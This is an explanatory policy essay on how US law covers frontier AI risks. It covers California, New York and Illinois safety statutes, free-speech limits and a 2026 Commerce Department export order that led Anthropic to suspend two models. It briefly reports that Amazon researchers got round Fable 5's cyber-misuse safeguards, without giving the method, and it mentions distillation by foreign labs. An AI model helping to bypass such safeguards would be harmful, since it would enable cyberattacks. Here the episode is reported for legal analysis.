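# Covering frontier AI risks through export controls, customer checks, liability, insurance and national-security powers

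## What AI safety laws written to survive free-speech challenges leave uncovered

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws mainly regulate the information developers give out, requiring them to publish a safety plan, report serious accidents and avoid misleading the public about their risks. Developers still largely decide whether a model is safe enough to release and what output it may give users.

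The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech, so legislators who restrict a language model's output can expect a lawsuit. A statute stands a better chance in court if it covers only disclosure, security and reporting and does not regulate content. Such a statute is called a speech-resilient law, and it leaves some risks uncovered. Some of these may fall under laws aimed at something other than speech: export controls, duties on sellers of chips and cloud computing to check their customers, tort liability (the law under which injured people sue for damages), compulsory insurance and national-security powers.

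### How free-speech law bears on AI safety

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so a developer may train its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents for any reason. If a legislature requires the same refusal, a court can review the requirement, and how strictly it does so depends on the kind of rule.

A content-based rule restricts words because of what they convey. A ban on explaining how to culture a pathogen is content-based, unlike a limit on loudspeaker volume. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules, which means the government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Preventing mass death would surely count as compelling. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a vaccine researcher and a poisoner can ask the same question, so a rule broad enough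 to stop dangerous answers will probably stop some harmless ones too. When a rule burdens speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest.

A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops expression before publication, and courts presume it unconstitutional. Requiring approval before an AI model is released, as is done for drugs and aircraft, could therefore face a free-speech challenge. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat a licence for releasing models as an "administrative" prior restraint, which they expect courts to allow if the procedure gives developers enough safeguards. They are less optimistic about a scheme for classifying AI research as secret, which would be a "classic" prior restraint, lawful only against a direct, immediate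 and irreparable danger. These are predictions, and Mark and Scher consider both policies sound, so a developer's lawyers would no doubt judge the odds differently.

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts tend to accept laws that make a business state plain facts about what it sells, but they are warier of laws that make it give its view on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is likewise a compelled opinion, so even a law that only requires disclosure carries some legal risk.

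### Whether outputs, code and weights are speech

Much of this depends on whether a model's output counts as speech and, if so, whose speech it is. Scholars who think it is speech disagree about the speaker. According to Peter Salib's article in the *Washington University Law Review*, Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute the output to the programmers, Cass Sunstein attributes it to the users, and Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson attribute it to the model's creators in many common cases. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton go further and argue that existing law does not rule out speech rights for a sufficiently complex AI.

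Salib himself thinks a model's output is nobody's protected speech. The model has no constitutional rights, so it cannot be the protected speaker. The developer isn't the speaker either, because it built the model to produce text on nearly any subject, including subjects it knows nothing about and opinions it would reject, and it cannot predict a given answer, let alone compose it. A user who asks a question isn't speaking the answer, just as someone who asks a friend a question isn't speaking the friend's reply. A company's speech rights derive from those of the humans behind it, so if no human has spoken, the company has no speech rights in the output.

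Salib thinks the First Amendment limits how legislatures can regulate AI outputs, because people have an interest in hearing what models produce, much as they have an interest in hearing foreigners abroad who lack First Amendment rights. If courts apply that comparison, a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest would be enough to uphold a rule. If they instead treat the output as a tool for making speech, like a loudspeaker, intermediate scrutiny applies. He expects rules against deadly outputs to survive under either standard. He thinks rules against false outputs would need careful drafting, and he expects rules against bigoted outputs to face the most difficulty.

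Salib's argument looks weakest on developers. He grants that they adjust a model after its main training, by rating its answers and training it on the ratings, but he thinks they do so only at a high level of generality. Yet developers decide which subjects a chatbot refuses and what tone it takes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as the platform's own expression, and a developer would say that its choices about refusals are of the same kind. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. Mark and Scher take a middle position, that the First Amendment likely covers text that people use a model to create but gives the model no rights as a separate speaker.

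Some judges in the encryption cases of the 1990s accepted source code as speech, roughly because a programmer can read it and learn a method from it. Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, make up a working model. Salib describes the calculations they define as too complex for any human to understand, and Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An argument for protecting weights is that researchers do download them to study, and that in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a limit on selling pharmacy records, which are data rather than prose.

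A legislator who wants a statute to work next year cannot wait for courts to settle whether AI output is protected speech. A rule about output would face strict scrutiny if it is, but would probably stand if Salib is right that it isn't. A law that requires only plans and reports avoids most of this legal risk.

### What the three statutes require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of these laws, California's SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

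A large developer must write and publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results, how it secures unreleased weights and how it would respond to an incident. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. With each new model, the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger.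 The law also protects employees who work on these risks when they report them.

The developer chooses what goes into the framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill set no particular standard for the disclosures. But the developer must follow the framework once it is public. A breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million, though only the state's Attorney General may sue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under that clause if they don't.

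New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it into line with California's law after Governor Kathy Hochul, signing the first version in December 2025, complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, where California gives 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the listed contents are names, addresses,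 major owners and contact persons.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, but Wilson Sonsini (2026) say the framework and audit duties take effect later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the audit duty to 1 January 2028 and describes an annual audit of compliance. Such an audit can catch a developer that ignores its duties, but a compliant developer may still have a dangerous model. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

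It is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from fear of the First Amendment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the late cuts to SB 53, including an audit requirement and a $10 million maximum penalty, to opponents' concerns. Hochul said she was worried about vagueness. Free-speech law may have had an unstated influence, but ordinary lobbying explains much of the restraint, and the gaps are the same in either case.

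### The five risks left open

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had provisions on shutdown, computing clusters and damages that SB 53 lacks. Compared with SB 1047, laws written to survive free-speech challenges leave five risks open: deployments that nobody can stop once they are found dangerous, dangerous content in outputs, publication of weights, training runs the state does not know about, and harm that nobody has to pay for.

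If a developer releases a new model that its own tests show can guide a novice through making a weapon, SB 53 requires it to summarise the test results by the day of release. If the developer committed in its framework to holding such a model back, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company in the "large" class. The statute's frontier-model chapter gives no official the power to halt the release or order the model withdrawn. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, and would have let the Attorney General seek an injunction.

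Safety laws raise the free-speech problem most directly when they regulate dangerous content in a model's outputs. Neither California's law nor New York's specifies what a model must refuse to answer. Both count expert-level weapons help as a catastrophic risk, but they leave the remedy to the developer's framework, and they exclude information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Salib argues that effective safety law has to target outputs directly, because nobody can specify or predict them in advance. If he is right, the laws most likely to survive a free-speech challenge are also the ones that address the danger least directly.

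A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and users never hold the weights, so the provider can add a filter, cut off a customer or switch the model off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Users can then train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. SB 53 requires the same transparency report for an open-weight release as for the launch of a hosted chatbot. Its security duty covers only unreleased weights, so it ends once they are published. Theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. Business groups asked the legislature to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, but the enacted text has no such clause and leaves the point unclear.

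States can also fail to learn of a training run. A large developer in California sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from using its models internally, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to report on a model until deployment, unless an incident occurs first. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to check whether a customer intended to train a covered model. SB 53 has no such requirement, so the state relies on developers to disclose their training runs.

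The threshold of 10^26 operations also leaves some models uncovered. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of o1-mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. They also ask whether the total should include failed runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data, and warn that developers may exploit uncertainty about what counts to stay under the threshold. They concede that the most powerful new models will probably exceed any threshold set today, so the gap mainly concerns smaller models with dangerous skills.

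These statutes do not make anyone pay for the harm AI causes. Their fines punish missing documents, false statements and broken promises, and the money does not go to victims. California's maximum fine is $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage at which a risk begins to count as catastrophic. SB 1047 tied its penalties to harm and capped them for a first offence at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or at least $10 million for the models it covered. The RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue. Both it and SB 53 leave duties under other law intact, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary tort claim, but neither statute makes that claim easier to win or requires the developer to insure against it.

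### Four questions for any other instrument

Four questions determine whether an export rule, a customer check, a lawsuit, an insurance mandate or an emergency power can close one of these gaps.

1. What authority does it rest on? A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme for models to need a new statute, because courts want clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic and political weight. An official who stretches an old statute to cover AI runs into the same demand.

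2. What legal limit does it meet? Calling a restriction an export rule does not remove the speech from it, so the First Amendment may still apply. Other limits come from exemptions within the statute itself, or from what a plaintiff has to prove.

3. Does it bind an American developer serving American users? Many national-security powers depend on a border crossing or a foreign party. The plainest case for a safety law has neither: a company in San Francisco offers a dangerous model to a customer in Chicago.

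4. Does it reach an open-weight release, before and after publication? Before publication the developer can still obey an order to keep the weights private. Afterwards the copies sit on the machines of strangers, some of them abroad, and an order to the developer does nothing about those.

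## Export controls on a hosted model: the Commerce Department's 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5, the version open to the public, stayed off for about 18 days. The department acted under export law, and its order led to the withdrawal in a single evening, whereas California's SB 53 gives no official the power to withdraw a model.

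Export controls govern which goods, software and know-how may leave the country and who may receive them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian products that also have military uses. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS can change the rules publicly, or it can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for a stated kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says these private letters are fairly routine for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and often precede public restrictions. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the Anthropic letter the first use of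 export controls to govern access to an AI model.

### From the letter of 12 June to the return of Fable

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the Treasury Secretary, and about a day of hurried talks followed, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

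The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The EAR treat anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign, so the order covered a French engineer on Anthropic's staff in California as well as a customer in Paris. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

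The two sides disagreed about how serious the safeguard failure was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said that other public models could reach the same level of capability. The company, which was judging its own product, later reported that every model it tested, including its own older and smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most advanced result in Amazon's report. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risk, and he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that does such work. Anthropic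 says that researchers from the same centre tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the government's evaluation.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what standard he had applied and whether other models with similar abilities would get the same treatment (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington. According to The Next Web (2026), the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction.

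On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), that let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The restriction on Fable 5 remained until Commerce lifted it on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July (Sawicki, 2026), so no court ruled on the order.

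Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own count, stops the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also promised to give the government early access to important new models, provide staff to work alongside official evaluators, and report serious bypasses promptly. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. It is hard to know which of these concessions ended the order.

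### The legal argument for the letter

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which allowed outside lawyers to examine its two legal grounds. The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

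Neither provision mentions AI models or chatbots. To base the order on them, Commerce needed the EAR to cover the models, which it treated as "technology". It also needed a customer's use of a model to count as an export or release of that technology. Finally, it needed a danger that fits the provisions and is wide enough to justify a ban on every foreigner in every country.

ECRA defines technology as information, tangible or intangible, that is necessary for the development, production or use of some other item. The drawings for a jet engine are technology because of their relation to the engine. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an alert on Mondaq, points out that the letter names no item to which Fable or Mythos stands in that relation. The firm also thinks this would be the first time that Commerce had treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.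 (The EAR's definition does contain the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.)

Commerce could answer that a model is its weights and architecture, so controlling the model means controlling both. That is probably its safest position on the meaning of "technology". Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* likewise treats access to weights as a probable release of technology.

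If the letter controlled only the weights, however, it accomplished very little. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so every customer could have stayed online. The control would have applied to foreign Anthropic employees who handle the weights, and Rozenshtein notes that these could include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

### A prompt and its answer as a release

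To reach customers, Commerce had to treat the use of a model as an export. The letter covers both sending a model out of the country and "release of the model" to a foreign national. The idea of release comes from the deemed-export rule in section 734.13 of the EAR. Under that rule, a company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil has exported it to the foreigner's own country. For example, showing a controlled design to a Brazilian engineer in Texas counts as exporting it to Brazil.

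A customer who types a prompt sees the answer but not the weights, architecture, source code or anything else comparable to a design. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays in the country. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not one because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

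BIS had taken a similar position on cloud software for years. According to Mayer Brown, BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied on the opinions widely, and they are still on the BIS website. An advisory opinion is weaker than a regulation, and BIS may change its position, but it is awkward for BIS to keep three opinions public while taking the opposite position in a private letter. Many in Congress seem to have understood the law as BIS previously did. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which it had little reason to do if the controls already applied.

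Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities from its models this way. If enough answers let someone roughly copy what the model can do, giving access to the model may amount to releasing the technology.

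Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. People can read the source code that programmers write, but in practice they cannot read the object code that computers run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, though this takes much effort and much is lost. The deemed-export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make handing over object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one, since chatbot users do not get even the object code.

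The comparison is weak in one respect. If Anthropic is right, American models have already been distilled, so the risk is more than theoretical. However, distillation takes a large number of queries. That risk might justify limiting bulk querying or banning known offenders, but it does not explain why a paralegal in Toronto may not ask a single question.

### The answers as the controlled technology

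Rozenshtein suggests a theory in which the export is the model's answer. If a model gives a foreign user real help with a cyberattack, that help may be "information necessary" to develop or use something the EAR already cover, such as software for carrying out attacks. This avoids the dispute over release, because the user has plainly received the help, whether or not access reveals the model.

This reading of the order comes closest to the danger that worried the government, but it fits Lutnick's letter badly. As Harvard Law Review replies, the letter requires a licence for two named models and does not single out any category of answers or any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Answers that the model has not yet produced are again only potential access, and most answers have nothing to do with weapons. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign use would need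 a preventive justification, that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

Treating the model's answers as exports would also bring back the free-speech problem that the state laws mostly avoid. Requiring a company to get a licence before it tells somebody something looks far more like a prior restraint than requiring one to ship a machine, and the EAR's exemption for published material exists partly because of that difference. A court that accepted the answers as exports would have good reason to ask whether they were also speech. If it followed Salib, it might uphold a narrow control on deadly answers, but a ban on every answer to every foreigner, including those living in the United States, would be much harder to defend.

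### A military-intelligence rule applied to the whole world

Even if access counted as a release, the ban's scope would still have to fit its legal grounds. Harvard Law Review finds it odd that Commerce relied on section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, for an order that covered all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown thinks public information about the models' offensive abilities gives Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military-intelligence services, but it can find no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground.

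Commerce would presumably say that it feared diversion. A hostile service can open an account through a front company in a friendly country, so a ban limited to accounts in China might not stop anyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter of 26 June refers to "diversion risks". Semafor had also reported that officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. An Anthropic spokesperson, however, said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with Anthropic. Concern about one partner supports a control on that partner, but it is a weak basis for a control that also covers Danish hospitals and Anthropic's own Canadian staff.

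The ECRA clause on emerging technologies suits a worldwide ban better because it has no list of countries, and it gives informing a person that a licence is required as an example of an interim control. But it applies only to technologies that the government has already identified as emerging, and the statute requires interagency and public-notice steps to identify them. The four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed those steps. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that none was required for an "is informed" letter. That may be true of letters under section 744.22, but those concern listed countries. Commerce appears to have used the regulation's quick procedure for a ban as broad as the statute allows, without meeting the conditions of either.

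The Commerce Department had more regular options. Mayer Brown mentions a holding category in the EAR, numbered 0Y521, in which BIS could publish a control on models above a stated technical threshold, so that every developer would know whether its models were covered. Harvard Law Review also considers the President's emergency sanctions powers but describes them as an even shakier legal basis, partly because the statute that grants them exempts "informational materials".

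### What a court could have reviewed

Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by any statute that could conceivably support it. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorization from Congress on matters of such importance. Rasser describes that doctrine as central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

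ECRA itself would have been an early obstacle to a court challenge. People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary, badly explained or contrary to law. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts functions under ECRA from that Act's chapter on judicial review and from its requirement of public notice and comment. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, including the First Amendment. It can also argue that the agency acted entirely outside its powers, but it must then show a plain violation of the statute, not just a doubtful reading of it. FedEx brought such a claim against the way BIS punishes carriers for prohibited shipments, which a federal appeals court in Washington considered and rejected in 2022.

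So the weaknesses in the letter might not have been enough. Harvard Law Review calls the treatment of a prompt as a release "a considerable stretch", and a judge could agree and still hesitate to call it a plain violation. The major questions doctrine would have helped Legion here, because it counts doubt about what Congress meant against the agency. It is uncertain how a court would have reconciled the doctrine with such narrow review.

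A control that lasts 18 days can also easily end before a judge has to decide whether it was lawful. Commerce lifted the last of the controls a week after Legion sued, and Anthropic, the party with the most at stake, complied and negotiated. No ruling therefore prevents BIS from sending a similar letter.

### Why Americans lost access

The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving US citizens in the United States, but they lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not separate them from other users within an hour and a half.

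A provider that could verify its users' nationality could have obeyed the order by closing only its foreign accounts, and could respond to a future order the same way. It would need proof of citizenship or permanent residence, because being physically in the United States is not enough under the deemed-export rule. For a business account, it would need that proof for each employee who uses the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law-firm alert, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls of this kind.

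If Anthropic checked its customers' identities, the export control would have no effect on American customers. A dangerous model would stay available to any American who wanted to misuse it, and a foreigner's only new obstacle would be finding an American willing to pass on the answers, which might break the EAR. The letter worked against risks such as domestic cyberattacks only because Anthropic lacked an identity check. Companies may be slow to build such checks, which are expensive and intrusive and drive customers away, but each further letter would give them more reason to build them.

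The partial exemption of 26 June reached further into domestic business than the original order did. Legally, Anthropic needed no licence to provide Mythos 5 to an American company whose users were all Americans, but in practice it restored the model to a government-approved list of American organisations. Semafor saw this as the beginning of government control over the release of frontier models, and what happened to OpenAI on the same day supports that view.

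### The voluntary review of new models

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a scheme for the government to see new models before the public does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National-security agencies build a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and participating developers are then asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model early. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outsiders cannot catch mistakes. The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

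The order describes all this as voluntary and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security argues that the order could hardly have required permits, because the President would have needed a statute to do so and the order invokes none.

On 26 June OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and attributed it to a government request. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. News came on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

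Critics on the left and right concluded that a de facto licensing system now existed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites the GPT-5.6 launch and the Anthropic order as its main evidence and warns that a president could secretly favour friendly companies. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion by 26 June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised officials for acting after release and without an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

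An official told CBS News in early August that the framework under the order was final, but the White House did not publish it. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left and right wanted the framework made public, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell from the public record, including which models it covers and who has access to it.

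Meanwhile the White House had added a second voluntary instrument, this one public. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls and audits. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary promises can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did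 not sign. The accord is closer to the state laws than to the June letter, because it concerns how a company checks itself and the dates agreed in December include none for government approval of a release.

### Whether the threat of a letter makes the review binding

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting the spread of a model whose developer skipped the June order's process, and that companies were now aware of this. A company that sells access worldwide and refuses the review could receive a letter, lose its foreign revenue at once and perhaps its American revenue too, and then have to argue about the meaning of "release" under a statute that leaves judges little to review. It therefore has good reason to accept thirty days of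 early access instead, even if its lawyers think the letter would be unlawful.

The threat has limits. It loses much of its force at home once a company can verify nationality. It is also a poor guide to what a company should do, because working with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch did not protect Anthropic. And it works only if officials are willing to withdraw a leading American product from the world market again, after the first attempt drew complaints from allies and both parties in Congress. The scheme seems about as binding as a regulator's private warning. Companies will usually comply, but nobody can sue to enforce it, and a later administration can drop it without telling anyone.

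Official requests backed by a threat can violate free-speech law. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent booksellers' suppliers notices about objectionable titles. The notices were formally only advice, but the suppliers knew that prosecution might follow, and the Supreme Court held the practice to be an unconstitutional prior restraint. The Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use the threat of enforcement to suppress speech. A developer that delayed a launch under pressure could build a case on these decisions, using Kessler's testimony as evidence. It would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech, which is unsettled, and it would have to be willing to sue the government that will review its next model.

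Rasser would replace the threat with a statute. He proposes an independent agency that reviews models for 30 days before release. When someone reports an acute danger, the agency would complete an emergency review in 72 hours and could then order temporary restrictions. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline for a written finding. Such a law would supply the authority that the June letter probably lacked, and it would cover an American company's American customers without relying on nationality. Because it would openly be a licensing scheme, it would also face the prior-restraint challenge that Mark and Scher think a carefully designed licence could survive. Congress has passed no such law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both chambers in November and that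 Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a frontier AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, with wider incident reporting and new disclosure and audit duties.

A letter like the one Anthropic received is much less of a threat to developers that publish their weights. Anthropic could comply because every user reached Fable 5 through its servers, but a developer can't shut off access to weights it has already published. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic says could reproduce Amazon's result, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing its weights. An export control can affect an open-weight model only if it applies to the weights themselves before they are published.

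## Export controls on model weights and the exemption for published ones

The United States has put model weights on an export control list only once. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly rationed advanced chips among countries, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Control List as a technology, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the restriction the first of its kind. Companies never had to comply with the control in practice, and BIS removed it in November 2026. It is still the best guide to how officials would control weights by public rule, and it exempted every model whose weights are published.

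### What ECCN 4E091 controlled

The entry applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations, roughly the threshold California later used in SB 53. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model on extra data, counted towards the total, and that "parameters" meant any value learned during training. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the entry did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code. BIS believed that no existing model yet met the conditions for control, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

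Exporting controlled weights to any country required a licence. An exception let companies headquartered in a group of close allies receive them without one, subject to security conditions if they stored the weights outside those countries. BIS would presume refusal for destinations outside the group. The rule also covered weights trained abroad in data centres equipped with chips under American export control.

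The control applied only to the weights. The rule's guidelines for approved foreign data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), expressly permitted access through an API, the interface over which customers send prompts to a hosted model. Under the guidelines, this would change only if the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States. In January 2025, BIS therefore did not treat a foreigner's use of a hosted model as requiring a licence, which is hard to reconcile with its letter to Anthropic 17 months later.

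The entry would have had little effect on an American developer serving American customers. The developer could train any model in the United States, sell access to it and give the weights to an American buyer, because none of that is an export. The entry might have made weights harder for foreign governments to obtain, but it set no safety requirements for models sold in the United States.

### How each open release would have freed closed models

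The entry excluded any model with published weights. It also excluded a closed model built on published weights if the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. Suppose a company downloads a published model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations and adds 3 × 10^25 of its own. The addition is less than a tenth of the original, so the company could keep the new weights private and export them without a licence under this entry.

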